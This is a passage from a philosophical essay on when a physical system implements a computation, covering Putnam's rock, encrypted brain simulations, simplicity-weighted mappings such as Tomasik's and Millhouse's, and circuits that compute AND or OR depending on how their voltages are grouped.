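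This reply shows that it doesn't matter who worked out the mapping, or when. It doesn't show that the mapping's length and the computation it requires are irrelevant, because these can be mathematical facts even if nobody works out the mapping. The number 1,591 has two prime factors even if nobody ever finds them. Similarly, it may be a fact about the rock and the program that every mapping between them either is extremely long or repeats the program's work. A functionalist can therefore require a mapping that is short and doesn't repeat the program's work. She doesn't have to say that anyone computes it, but she must say how she measures length and work, and why experience should depend on them.

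### A brain simulation under encryption

The rule for a rock is easy to find but slow to apply. Encryption can produce a rule that takes little time to apply but is hard to find. *Fully homomorphic encryption*, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first achieved, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy scheme shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit, we add a small even number and a multiple of 101:

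- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 4,040 = 4,047;
- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 5,757 = 5,761.

To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and read an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. Here the remainders are 7 and 4, so the two encrypted bits are 1 and 0. Someone without the key can still add the encrypted numbers to get 9,808, which leaves a remainder of 11 and so decrypts to 1, or multiply them to get 23,314,767, which leaves 28 and so decrypts to 0. Both answers are right, and adding and multiplying bits is enough to build any digital circuit. Real schemes use much larger numbers and have to keep the remainders from growing too large.

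Jason Resch's 2017 mailing-list message *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* applies this to a simulated brain. Resch replaces every addition and multiplication in the simulator with its encrypted counterpart and gives the encrypted brain state to someone else, who computes a year of the brain's activity and returns the result. When Resch decrypts it, he has the state of his brain a year later, presumably including memories of any toothaches from that year.

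*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* (Aaronson, 2014) reports a version by Andy Drucker in which the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. The question is whether it is producing your consciousness.

With the key, the mapping from the computer's memory to the simulated brain is short and quick to apply. It consists of the memory locations, the key and the instruction to take remainders, or whatever a more secure scheme uses instead. Applying it takes no longer at the millionth step than at the first. Without the key, finding the mapping may be hopeless. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys at a rate of 10¹⁸ a second would take about ten trillion years, though nobody has proved that there isn't a faster way. Aaronson has noted on his blog that many of these schemes would be broken if a quantum computer could fully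 solve a problem called learning with errors.

Jessica Taylor argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025) that the encrypted simulation is probably conscious if ordinary digital minds can be. When the key is next to the computer, the encryption hides nothing in practice and is just another layer of software. Taylor imagines a company that encrypts its simulated workers to get their work done without anyone having to experience it. The decrypted work might include papers about consciousness, and it would be strange if nobody had been conscious while writing them. Taylor then moves the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. No single centimetre seems able to end the experience. Finally, Taylor destroys the key. If that ended the experience, whether the simulation was conscious would depend on a distant event that doesn't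 affect the computer.

The steps about moving and destroying the key are convincing, because the computer stays the same. A functionalist can more easily resist the first step, which adds the encryption. The encrypted bits affect one another as the program requires, and would have done so from other states too, but they also contain information about how they were produced. In the toy scheme, the product stands for 0 and leaves a remainder of 28, which is 7 × 4, so it contains information about the two numbers that went into it. Mallah's first rule of independence, taken strictly, seems to forbid this. Taylor calls a view that accepts digital minds but rejects encrypted ones "picky quasi-functionalism". Such a view would need a better justification than its convenient answer to this case.

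Aaronson considers a different reason for saying no. He explores the view, without claiming to know it is right, that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly turn microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. He suggests that an encrypted simulation might not meet this condition, because we can't assume that those fluctuations are encrypted too. The condition concerns the physics of the system, not how much computation the mapping takes.

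### Whether a mind can be too hard to find

Taylor concludes from the case that someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe still couldn't efficiently work out what the encrypted mind experiences, although the mind knows. Taylor thinks this leaves three options. The mind may exceed reality as a whole, the reality behind physics may have more computing power than physics does, or reality may contain information that physics leaves out. Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive, and either of the others would make strict physicalism false.

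A reader replied with the example of a rainbow. The state of the air and the light determines how the rainbow looks, even if nobody could efficiently calculate its appearance from the positions of all the particles. Likewise, a physical state can determine an experience even if nobody could efficiently reconstruct the experience from it. Taylor answered that it isn't clear whether the rainbow is hard to reconstruct in the way an encrypted mind is, and that if producing an experience takes a hard computation, we should expect that computation to happen somewhere.

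But the encrypted computer is already performing the computation that matters, though somewhat more slowly. An outsider would need trillions of years to find the key, but the experience doesn't depend on anyone looking for it. Taylor's three options arise only if whatever is physically real must also be quick to work out, and the rainbow is a good reason to doubt that.

Vanessa Kosoy, by contrast, defends the view that there is no experience inside the encryption. She was commenting on a case by the physicist Daniel Gottesman, which Aaronson describes in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key for encryption, but not the private key for decryption. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key and lets the encrypted Alice read the encrypted emails.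 If there is experience inside, the encrypted Alice can now read them, but telling anyone outside what the emails contain would take as long as breaking the code.

On Kosoy's account, the universe runs a program only if a different output from the program would have changed the universe's physical history. She evaluates that condition using Alice's model of physics and mathematics. Alice can't predict how her behaviour would show up in the encrypted data, so the data are more or less random under her model. The program therefore isn't running on this account, and Alice should expect to experience nothing. Kosoy says there may be an exception if Alice knows the private key or has enough computing power to break the code.

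This is a consistent way to make the difficulty of finding a mapping matter, but it implies that whether Alice feels anything depends on what she knows about cryptography, which is hard to accept. If we told her the key, she might begin to have experiences, even though the machinery that simulates the rest of her brain would be working just as before.

Even if we know a key, there may be more than one experience to find. In a deliberately insecure version of the toy scheme, the number 11 decrypts to 1 with the key 5, because dividing 11 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, and to 0 with the key 7, because dividing by 7 leaves 4. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, show that we can build a single encrypted file that decrypts to any two inputs we choose. With one key, the simulated person might be hearing someone ask her name, and with the other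 she might be watching a cat play with yarn, but the computer goes through the same run in both cases. Wegloop and Vach assume that systems with the same behaviour have the same experience, derive two different experiences from one run, and conclude that no computer can simulate consciousness.

Wegloop and Vach consider the answer that the run produces both experiences, and reject it because any physical process would then produce a great many. That doesn't follow if we take into account how long a mapping is and how much time it takes to compute. Both keys give mappings that are short and quick, and the rock has no such mapping for a brain. Wegloop and Vach also point out that the encrypted program could conduct two video calls with the number of evaluations normally needed for one. If both callers get sensible answers, it is not absurd to say that the computer is doing two things.

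### Short and quick at the same time

The difficulty of finding a mapping is a poor guide to experience because it can change while the system stays the same. Wolpert and Korbel imagine people discovering an alien computer and its instruction manual. Burning the manual would make the mapping much harder to find without changing the experience of any mind inside the computer.

The time needed to apply a mapping is a better criterion, but a limit on time alone can't exclude the rock, because a lookup in the billion-bit table takes only about 20 comparisons. A limit on description length alone lets in the 11,000-bit rule. A functionalist can exclude both the table and the rule by requiring a single mapping that is short *and* quick to apply. The real computer has such a mapping, and so does the encrypted simulation, whether or not anyone still has the key. Instead of limiting length, some authors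 would give every mapping some weight, with more for shorter ones.

There is a reason why experience would track this combined limit. If every short mapping onto a rock is slow and every quick one is long, then the mapping either carries out the program's steps or stores them, and the rock doesn't go through them. Computational functionalists think that the steps matter, so they have grounds to say that the computation isn't taking place in the rock. The mapping's length or slowness would be a symptom of the rock's lacking the right organisation, not the cause of its lacking experience.

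However, the amount of computation a mapping does is a matter of degree. Suppose a device goes directly from every tenth state of a program to the next tenth state. A short mapping can fill in the nine missing states by running the program for at most nine steps, however long the device has been going. For a machine of fixed size, complexity theory gives no reason to accept nine steps but reject ninety or nine thousand, because all of these numbers are constants. An engineer can choose whichever limit is convenient, but a functionalist who chooses one has decided by convention which devices have mental states such as toothaches.

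## Ranking mappings by simplicity

A functionalist can avoid choosing a limit by counting every mapping and giving simpler ones more weight. Paul Almond, a former programmer and teacher, defended this idea in the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Almond imagines a mind in a virtual world that gradually encrypts itself, making the mind slightly harder to find at each step. One could say that the mind ceases to exist once the shortest program that can find it is longer than the mind's own program. Almond calls this cutoff arbitrary. If the mind's program had 10²¹ bits, the mind would still exist when finding it took a program of 10²¹ bits, but not when it took one more bit. A commenter, SilasBarta, replied that nobody would buy a computer whose answers they had to check by hand. Almond agreed, but said he would want his money back long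 before the finding program was that long.

He proposes instead that a mind has a *measure*, the proportion of all possible finding programs that find it. Suppose the shortest such program has 10 bits and the computer ignores anything after them. Among strings of any greater length, one in 1,024 begins with those 10 bits and so finds the mind. In general, a shortest program of K bits gives a measure of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Each further step of encryption makes the measure smaller, but it never reaches zero.

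Almond uses the measure to work out what a mind should expect. Suppose we run two simulations of the same person, who doesn't know which one she is in. In one she is about to see a red ball, and in the other a blue ball. If the measure is 2⁻ᴷ and the blue-ball simulation takes one more bit to find than the red-ball one, she should give blue a probability of one in three. If it takes ten more bits, the probability is one in 1,025.

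Peter Godfrey-Smith arrived at a similar view from a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* describes Godfrey-Smith's example of a machine that sells a Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine has three states: empty, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. If we drop the coins into a bucket of water instead, each coin puts the water into a new state and makes ripples that disturb the air in a unique way. We can build an output device that treats some of these disturbances as "no Coke yet", some as "Coke" and the rest as "Coke and 5 cents change". The bucket then behaves like the machine, and we can group the water's states as Putnam grouped the rock's. So requiring the right inputs and outputs doesn't exclude many systems, because we can add them to almost anything.

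Godfrey-Smith concluded that we need to limit which physical states we may group together. He chose a "gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations" among systems with the right inputs and outputs, according to Tomasik on the website Reducing Suffering.

Schiller prefers a yes-or-no test. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing the organisation of the system's later behaviour. A drinks machine passes, because we could swap its state when it holds 5 cents in the morning with its state when it holds 5 cents in the afternoon. The bucket fails, because we would have to rebuild the output device after the swap. But if we put a state from someone's childhood into her adult brain, she would surely behave differently afterwards. The test therefore needs some tolerance, and how much is a matter of degree.

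### Tomasik's formula

Tomasik turns the gradient into a calculation. Let *p* be a physical system and *i* an interpretation, which is his word for a mapping. Let c(p,i) be the computation that *p* performs under *i*, V(c) the moral value of a computation, and w(p,i,c) the weight of the interpretation. Then:

> value of *p* = Σᵢ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i))

The sum covers every possible interpretation, and the weights for each system add up to 1. For the weights, Tomasik suggests

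> w(p,i,c) ∝ 2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length of the shortest program that takes a complete description of the system and outputs the state of the computation at each step.

Suppose a system had only three interpretations, and we use negative values for pain:

| K | Weight | Value of the computation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.799 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 bits | 0.200 | −100 | −20 |
| 20 bits | 0.0008 | −1,000,000 | −781 |

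The system's value is about −801, and nearly all of it comes from the interpretation with the least weight. A long mapping can therefore matter if the computation is important enough. But the rock's mapping is so long that no toothache could be bad enough to compensate. If a tidy computer's mapping takes 300 bits, the rock's 11,000-bit mapping is 10,700 bits longer, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³²²¹.

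Tomasik would also let reliability and counterfactuals affect the weight. Someone who insists on the counterfactual condition can set the weight to zero whenever a system fails it. Tomasik would rather lower the weight, so the weight given to Bishop's robot falls gradually as Bishop deletes its unused branches. This avoids a sudden loss of experience, but the objection to counting unused branches remains.

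The ranking can even help distinguish pleasure from pain. In one of Tomasik's examples, an agent repeats an action three times and receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111. It then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000 for further repetitions and starts avoiding the action. If we read the strings as ordinary binary numbers, the later rewards are 15, 11 and 8, and it is odd that the agent stops. In two's complement, a common code in which a leading 1 marks a negative number, they are −1, −5 and −8, and the agent's behaviour makes sense. The first reading remains possible, but it requires a more complicated account of the agent.

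### Millhouse's criterion

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, uses simplicity in a rule for implementation that doesn't involve moral value. He treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, such as a finger pushing a button. Counterfactuals true of the machine must have counterparts true of the system. Millhouse then compares rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, hoping to distinguish between them objectively.

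A short mapping is less impressive if the machine is very simple. Millhouse therefore judges an interpretation's length relative to K(M), the description length of the machine M, as he explains in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018). He admits that he had been somewhat vague about what exactly K(M) is. One way to make the comparison is to subtract the length of the mapping from K(M), counting the start state as part of the machine:

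| System and machine | Mapping | K(M) | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy computer, million-step program | 300 | 11,000 | 10,700 |
| Rock, same program | 11,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Computer with scattered memory, same program | 30,000 | 11,000 | −19,000 |
| Rock, two-state automaton | 20 | 10 | −10 |

As with the earlier ratio of description lengths, the rock gains nothing and scattered memory worsens a computer's score. Here the computer with scattered memory even scores worse than the rock.

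Millhouse's answer to a related objection may help. Joslin argued in 2006 that features such as virtual memory make the mapping for an ordinary computer very complicated, and Millhouse replies that this overstates the complexity. Millhouse seems right, because the computer keeps a record of where it has put each piece of data, and a mapping can use that record instead of listing every move. Similarly, a mapping for scattered memory could use the wiring from the processor to each cell instead of listing 1,000 locations. Whether this takes fewer than 11,000 bits depends on the wiring.

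### What changes with the language

Description length depends on the language in which we write the programs. A mapping may take 300 bits in one language and 450 in another. The *invariance theorem*, which Millhouse traces to Andrey Kolmogorov, limits the difference. For any two languages A and B that can express every program, there is a constant *c* such that for every *x*:

> |K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

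We can prove this by putting a translator in front of a program written in language A so that it runs in language B. The translator has the same length for every program, so no description has to grow by more than that length. The same argument works from B to A.

Suppose a translator between two languages is 200 bits long in either direction. Switching languages can then make each mapping's description up to 200 bits longer or shorter, so the difference in length between two mappings' descriptions can change by up to 400 bits.

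| Mapping | First language | Second language, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy computer | 300 | 500 |
| Rock | 11,000 | 10,800 |
| Close rival 1 | 300 | 500 |
| Close rival 2 | 400 | 200 |

The rock's mapping is still 10,300 bits longer than the computer's. But the second rival goes from 100 bits longer than the first to 300 bits shorter. Tomasik's formula therefore gives the first rival about 10³⁰ times as much weight as the second in the original language, but gives the second about 10⁹⁰ times as much as the first in the new one.

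Several mappings are often almost equally simple. In one of Tomasik's examples, a machine receives 0001 and 0001 and outputs 0010. This could mean 1 + 1 = 2. If we read the digits from right to left, the machine turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if we instead swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. An instruction to read from the right adds only a few bits to a mapping's description, and in some description languages it may be the default.

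The theorem sets no limit on the translator's length. We could give a language a command that stands for the rock's entire 11,000-bit rule. The rock's mapping would then take only a few bits, and the theorem would still hold, with a constant of about 11,000. Any such constant becomes negligible once descriptions are long enough. But a functionalist wants to know about a particular brain during a particular toothache, and for a single case we can always find a language that reverses the ranking.

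Almond saw this difficulty and looked for a language as free as possible from bias towards particular uses. He wanted to test two languages against each other without appealing to a third language, to hardware or to physics. Such a test could expose the special command, because defining the extended language in the ordinary one takes 11,000 bits, while the reverse takes hardly any. But two languages that each need a long translator for the other would tie. One commenter on steven0461's post objected that Almond really wanted a language with a prejudice in favour of whatever is simple in reality, rather than one without prejudice. Bennett (2024) makes a related point about theories of intelligence in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that simplicity is a property of a description's form and that its connection to what something does depends on interpretation.

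The best reply is to use the ranking only where the gap is large. A translator between any two languages that people would normally consider is much shorter than 10,000 bits, or at least we can choose a family of languages for which this is true. We can then exclude the rock without having to choose between close rivals. This is a reasonable compromise, but it still needs a reason for leaving the language with the special command out of the family.

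### Simple computations everywhere

Tomasik points out that his formula gives the most weight to very simple computations. Consider an automaton that moves from its first state to its second on any input. We can find it in a rock by calling the rock's condition before noon the first state and its condition after noon the second. This mapping takes only a few bits to describe, and it is robust because it depends only on the time, whatever happens to the rock. The formula also favours short runs. For three steps of our million-step machine, even a complete table takes only 3,000 bits.

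Simple computations, such as those with two states, may dominate the total moral value even if each has almost none, because they have large weights and occur everywhere in physics, while brains are rare. Tomasik considers accepting this, and with it the possibility that suffering in fundamental physics outweighs everything else. A functionalist who is reluctant to accept this can say that no experience accompanies a two-state computation, so its value is exactly zero. That is an additional claim about which computations suffice for experience, and it can't be derived from simplicity.

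Millhouse's comparison with K(M) is a more direct answer, since a 20-bit mapping onto a 10-bit machine saves nothing. Tomasik considers another, based on Bayes' theorem. We pretend that the computation *c*, under interpretation *i*, generated the physical system *p*, and ask how probable *c* and *i* are given *p*:

> P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) × P(c,i)

The last factor favours simple computations, while the one before it favours detailed ones, because they leave less of the system's physical behaviour to chance. Tomasik hoped the product might favour something in between, but saw that it probably wouldn't. Suppose that describing a computer as running a program leaves 1,000 bits of physical detail unexplained at every step. A full physical description takes a million more bits at the start but explains everything. After 1,000 steps, the two totals of description plus unexplained detail are equal.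 After that, the physical description has the smaller total, so with enough data the most probable "computation" is the laws of physics.

Subtracting the mapping's length from K(M) also makes the system's complete physics the best interpretation. If M is the complete physics, the mapping can take each state to itself, so it has almost no length, while K(M) is enormous. A brain and a chip differ in their physics, so if only the best interpretation counted, they could never perform the same computation, and the material would matter after all.

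A functionalist can avoid this by dropping the requirement that a system's weights add up to 1. She can then judge each computation separately and say that a system performs it if some mapping onto it saves enough bits. The laws of physics would save more bits, but this would no longer reduce the program's weight. This approach fits Chalmers's view that one system can implement many automata. She also has to decide how many bits are enough.

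### Who writes the physical description

Tomasik's K requires a complete description of the system, and the vocabulary chosen for that description can hide the complexity of a contrived mapping. Putnam, for example, defined state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7". If *a* and *b* are basic terms in our physical vocabulary, we need only a few bits to map *a* to A and *b* to B.

The problem resembles Nelson Goodman's example of "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time, or if it is blue and not observed before then. "Green" seems simpler to us, but it has the longer definition in a language that starts from "grue" and a word for the opposite combination.

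David Lewis's theory of natural properties offers the best reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that Lewis thought some properties are perfectly natural, and that physics has a central role in finding out which. One property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This ranking doesn't depend on our interests, and would hold even if intelligent life had never existed. If we must describe the rock by properties such as mass and charge, we can't use *a* as a basic term.

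The theory also handles Sprevak's radio fairly well. A short program converts a description of the field by frequency into one by total strength, so the choice between them has little effect on large gaps in simplicity between mappings.

Many philosophers reject Lewis's idea that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that many ordinary properties may have only infinitely long definitions in perfectly natural terms, in which case greenness and grueness would be equally natural. We can reduce this problem by describing physical quantities to a fixed number of decimal places, but we then have to choose the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* adds that the ranking may depend on which ways of combining predicates we allow. Functionalists also can't leave the list of perfectly natural properties entirely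 open, because some dualists include consciousness on it, and if they are right, computation doesn't explain consciousness.

Even with an agreed list, the material a system is made of could matter again. Tomasik credits Tim Cooijmans with the idea that neurons' firing rates represent quantities more naturally than binary numbers do. If reading binary numbers takes an extra 50 bits, a digital simulation of a brain gets about a quadrillionth of the weight the brain gets. The simulation could equally have the advantage, because a brain's neurons don't form a tidy grid, and describing how to find and read them might take thousands more bits. Either result is bad for the view that the material makes no difference. Tomasik mentions Godfrey-Smith's own warning that some criteria for natural realizations may bring back physical features that functionalism was meant to be neutral about.

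### Whether many poor mappings add up

Each contrived mapping has a tiny weight, but there are so many that their combined weight may not be tiny. The number of possible strings doubles with each extra bit, while the weight of each string halves. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple because many programs compute it, so we should add up all those programs, giving longer ones less weight. Almond's measure already counts every finding program.

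For a fixed output, such as the record of one run, this makes little difference. Leonid Levin proved that if no program is the beginning of another, the combined weight of all programs that produce the output is at most a constant times 2⁻ᴷ. So poor mappings can't together weigh as much as a mapping thousands of bits shorter unless a much shorter mapping also exists.

But many different runs might each produce a toothache. If a run from any of our machine's start states would produce one, the rock's rule no longer has to specify a start state, and its length falls from 11,000 bits to 10,000. That is still 9,700 bits longer than the tidy computer's rule.

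The number of systems is a bigger problem for this approach than the number of mappings. Tomasik counts any subset of the universe as a physical system. A speck of dust with 20,000 atoms has 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets. If each subset had a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰ for implementing a toothache, their combined weight would be 2⁹⁰⁰⁰, and the speck would matter far more than any person.

We can prevent this by including the bits needed to pick out the subset. A typical subset of 20,000 atoms takes about 20,000 bits to specify, which brings the total back down to about 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰. But then we also have to include the bits needed to specify where people are. Someone whose position in the universe takes ten more bits to specify than her neighbour's would count for about a thousandth as much. Tomasik has a looser reason for thinking the total is small. He guesses that a contrived mapping from a wall to his brain should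 get about as much weight as the probability that random particles would form such a brain, though he says he hasn't worked this out rigorously.

### What the weight is a weight of

Almond interprets the measure as a guide to probability. He says a mind with a tiny measure wouldn't feel any different, so its toothache would hurt as much as ours. In his view, a smaller measure means something like fewer observers, although he doesn't think there are absolute numbers to count.

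The commenter loqi objected that if both simulations exist, the person will certainly see both a red ball and a blue one. Almond answered with a case in which a billion computers run the red simulation and only one runs the blue. It seems natural to expect red there, which supports counting physical computers. But a mind that is easier to find doesn't have more computers running it, so Almond needs a further argument for counting the programs that find it.

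Tomasik also says that weights are probabilities "in some sense", because choosing an interpretation is like choosing the simplest scientific theory that fits the data. But a scientist who gives a theory a probability of 0.8 assumes that it is either true or false. If weights are probabilities of this kind, there must already be a fact about which interpretation is right, and simplicity is only evidence about which one it is. We would still need the rule of implementation that makes that interpretation right.

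We could instead treat the weight as a degree of consciousness. On the 2⁻ᴷ formula, a simulation that takes ten more bits to describe would feel a toothache about a thousandth as much. Encrypting it with a 128-bit key would reduce the feeling by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁸. The company in Taylor's example would have nearly succeeded in sparing its simulated workers any experience, yet they would still do the same work and complain about the same toothaches.

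Tomasik treats the weight mainly as moral importance. He thinks consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, so we decide how much a contrived interpretation counts. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he finds no fundamental discontinuities in the physics of different organisms and infers that our valuations shouldn't have any either, though they can change very steeply. If the encrypted workers trouble him, he can revise the formula until it fits his considered judgements.

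A realist about experience can't do this. If the workers' toothaches are as real as ours, there must be a fact about which weights are right, and so about which language and formula are right. The weights must add up to 1, which rules out a formula such as 1/K, because it shrinks too slowly for the sum over all mappings to be finite. But 4⁻ᴷ would work too, and it would make a mapping that is ten bits longer count for about a millionth as much, rather than about a thousandth as under 2⁻ᴷ. Almond says that weighting interpretations makes the world statistically predictable even if every interpretation is real. Since we do find our experience orderly, this may give a realist some reason to favour simpler mappings, but it doesn't show which formula is correct.

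She may do better with a cutoff. Suppose that mappings of up to 5,000 bits count and longer ones don't. If we switch to a language that changes each mapping's length by at most 200 bits, the tidy computer's mapping stays below the limit and the rock's stays above it. Only mappings within 200 bits of the limit can change sides. With weights, the same switch can alter the ratio between any two mappings' weights by a factor of up to 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. A cutoff also treats a brain and a chip alike if both their mappings are below the limit, even if one is 50 bits longer than the other.

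In exchange, she has to accept the sudden jump that Almond objected to. Millhouse considers thresholds without endorsing one, and proposes that implementation comes in degrees. Degrees are easier to accept for computation than for pain, which seems either to occur or not, however faint. But if there is an exact limit, nobody could discover it by experiment, because a simulated patient just above the limit would describe her toothache in the same words as one just below it.

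## When one device performs several computations at once

A functionalist can exclude rocks by requiring a system to have separate parts that respond to one another, or by requiring a mapping that is both short and quick to apply. Ordinary electronic circuits rightly pass these tests, but a single circuit can pass them under two different mappings, neither of them contrived.

### Renaming the voltages

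The gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts computes AND or OR, depending on which voltage we call "true".

| Inputs | Output | If 5 volts is "true" | If 5 volts is "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

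In the last column, the output is "true" whenever at least one input is true, as OR requires.

The same thing happens with numbers. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe an adder that becomes a multiplier if we read every number *x* as 2ˣ. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules rely on this. The user adds two lengths, and because the scales are logarithmic, the total length gives the product.

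A functionalist has a good reply to these cases. Whichever way we read the gate, one combination of inputs leads to one output, and the other three lead to the other output. She can say that experience depends only on this pattern, and that "AND" and "OR" are two names for it. Someone who thinks that experience depends on what a system's states represent can't give this reply, because renaming the voltages changes what they represent.

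### Regrouping the voltages

Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish renaming from a different kind of ambiguity, which comes from grouping the physical states differently. Shagrir gives the example of a device that distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high only if both inputs are high, low only if both are low, and middle otherwise.

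To read the device as handling 0s and 1s, we have to choose a voltage boundary between them. If we put it at 5 volts, low and middle both count as 0. If we put it at 2.5 volts, middle and high both count as 1. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

| Inputs | Output | Boundary at 5 volts | Boundary at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
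| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set at 5 volts, and an OR gate if it is set at 2.5 volts. Unlike Putnam's mapping, neither of these uses disjunctions of unrelated states, and both describe the same wires at the same time. Each also covers inputs that never occur, so the device satisfies Chalmers's conditions under both mappings.

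Moving the boundary does more than rename the states, because it changes which physical differences count. A rise from 2 to 3 volts changes the bit if the boundary is at 2.5 volts but not if it is at 5. A rise from 4 to 6 volts changes the bit if the boundary is at 5 volts but not if it is at 2.5.

A functionalist who cares only about patterns could object that AND and OR are the same pattern, as she said about the renamed gate. They are, but the two groupings can put the device in different states of that pattern. When both inputs are low, the device has the one combination of inputs that produces the rarer output under the OR grouping, but one of the three that produce the more common output under the AND grouping.

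Other devices give two different patterns, depending on which levels count as 1. In an example from Papayannopoulos and colleagues, the output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the device is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. If middle also counts as 1, it is an OR gate. XOR outputs 1 for two of the four combinations of inputs and OR for three, so no renaming of 0 and 1 can turn one into the other.

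The device's behaviour limits how we can group its voltages. Suppose we put low and high in one group and middle in the other. In Shagrir's device, two low inputs give a low output, but a low and a high input give a middle one. In both cases the two inputs belong to the first group, but the outputs belong to different groups, so we can't write a table of inputs and outputs for this grouping. There are three ways to divide the three voltage ranges into two groups, and the physics excludes only this one.

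### From gates to minds

Shagrir acknowledges that the boundary must stay in the same place throughout a circuit, so we can't read four of his devices in a row as AND, OR, AND, OR by moving it from gate to gate. But we can get this pattern by alternating them with another of his devices, which is an AND gate with either boundary because its output is always in the lower of its two inputs' ranges. The row is then AND, AND, AND, AND with the boundary at 5 volts and AND, OR, AND, OR with it at 2.5 volts. These patterns differ because a 0 from one AND gate forces the next AND gate to output 0, whereas an OR gate that receives a 0 can still output either value.

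If both inputs to the AND-only device are 3 volts, it outputs about 3 volts. It is then computing 0, 0 → 0 with one boundary and 1, 1 → 1 with the other. Shagrir infers that a machine could run the same mind's program twice at once, with each run in a different state. One mind might see a ball as wholly red while the other sees it as wholly blue, and neither would have to know about the other. He has no proof, since nobody knows which program would suffice for a mind, but he thinks the laws of nature allow such a machine.

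With three voltage ranges, this is harder than Shagrir suggests. Computers need inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A middle voltage counts as 0 when the boundary is at 5 volts and as 1 when it is at 2.5. To invert a middle voltage under both boundaries, a device would need an output both above 5 volts and below 2.5, which is impossible. One of Shagrir's examples fails for a similar reason. He describes a device as an XOR gate with one boundary and a NAND gate, which gives the opposite output to AND, with the other. But by his description, two middle inputs give a middle output. With the boundary at 2.5 volts, the device then turns 1, 1 into 1, where a NAND gate should output 0.

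A fourth range would solve this, and Shagrir allows for gates with more than three. The four ranges, from lowest to highest, could stand for 00, 01, 11 and 10. Each wire would then carry two independent bits, much as some flash memory stores two bits per cell using four levels of charge. With suitable gates, any two computations with the same wiring diagram could run on the same wires.

But this looks like two computers that share their wires. Chalmers expects a computer that runs two suitable AI programs to contain two minds, and sharing wires isn't much stranger than sharing a processor. The three-range devices are more puzzling because their computations aren't independent. Any wire that carries a 1 when the boundary between 0 and 1 is at 5 volts also carries a 1 when the boundary is at 2.5 volts.

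### Whether physics favours one grouping

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that physics alone does not single out one computation as the one a system performs. They treat the choice of how to group a system's physical states as part of a general problem in statistical mechanics. The exact state of a gas at a given moment is its microstate. *Macrovariables*, such as the volume of the gas or the distribution of energy among its particles, each group many microstates together. Since the possible microstates form a continuum, there are infinitely many ways to group them.

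On their analysis, a computation requires a dynamics, which is how the microstate changes under the laws of motion, and a value assignment, which maps certain groups of microstates to "0" and "1". As with Putnam's rock, the laws of motion determine the sequence of physical states but not the value assignment.

Hemmo and Shenker use the simple mapping account as a working hypothesis, but say they need only the modest claim that some systems complex enough to compute will perform more than one computation at once, whatever further conditions we put on implementation. They don't prove this separately, but rely on examples in the literature, including Shagrir's. The examples are enough, because one device with two good groupings establishes the claim.

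Hemmo and Shenker also say that all groupings have the same status in physics. They argue that macrovariables that obey neat regularities, such as the pressure and volume of a gas, are no more real than others. That may be so, but a functionalist needs only a physical difference that explains why some groupings bring experience and others don't. One such difference is whether the present groups determine which groups come next. This excluded the grouping of low with high, and it would exclude most ways of grouping the states of a brain. But it doesn't distinguish AND from OR, so Hemmo and Shenker are right about the remaining cases.

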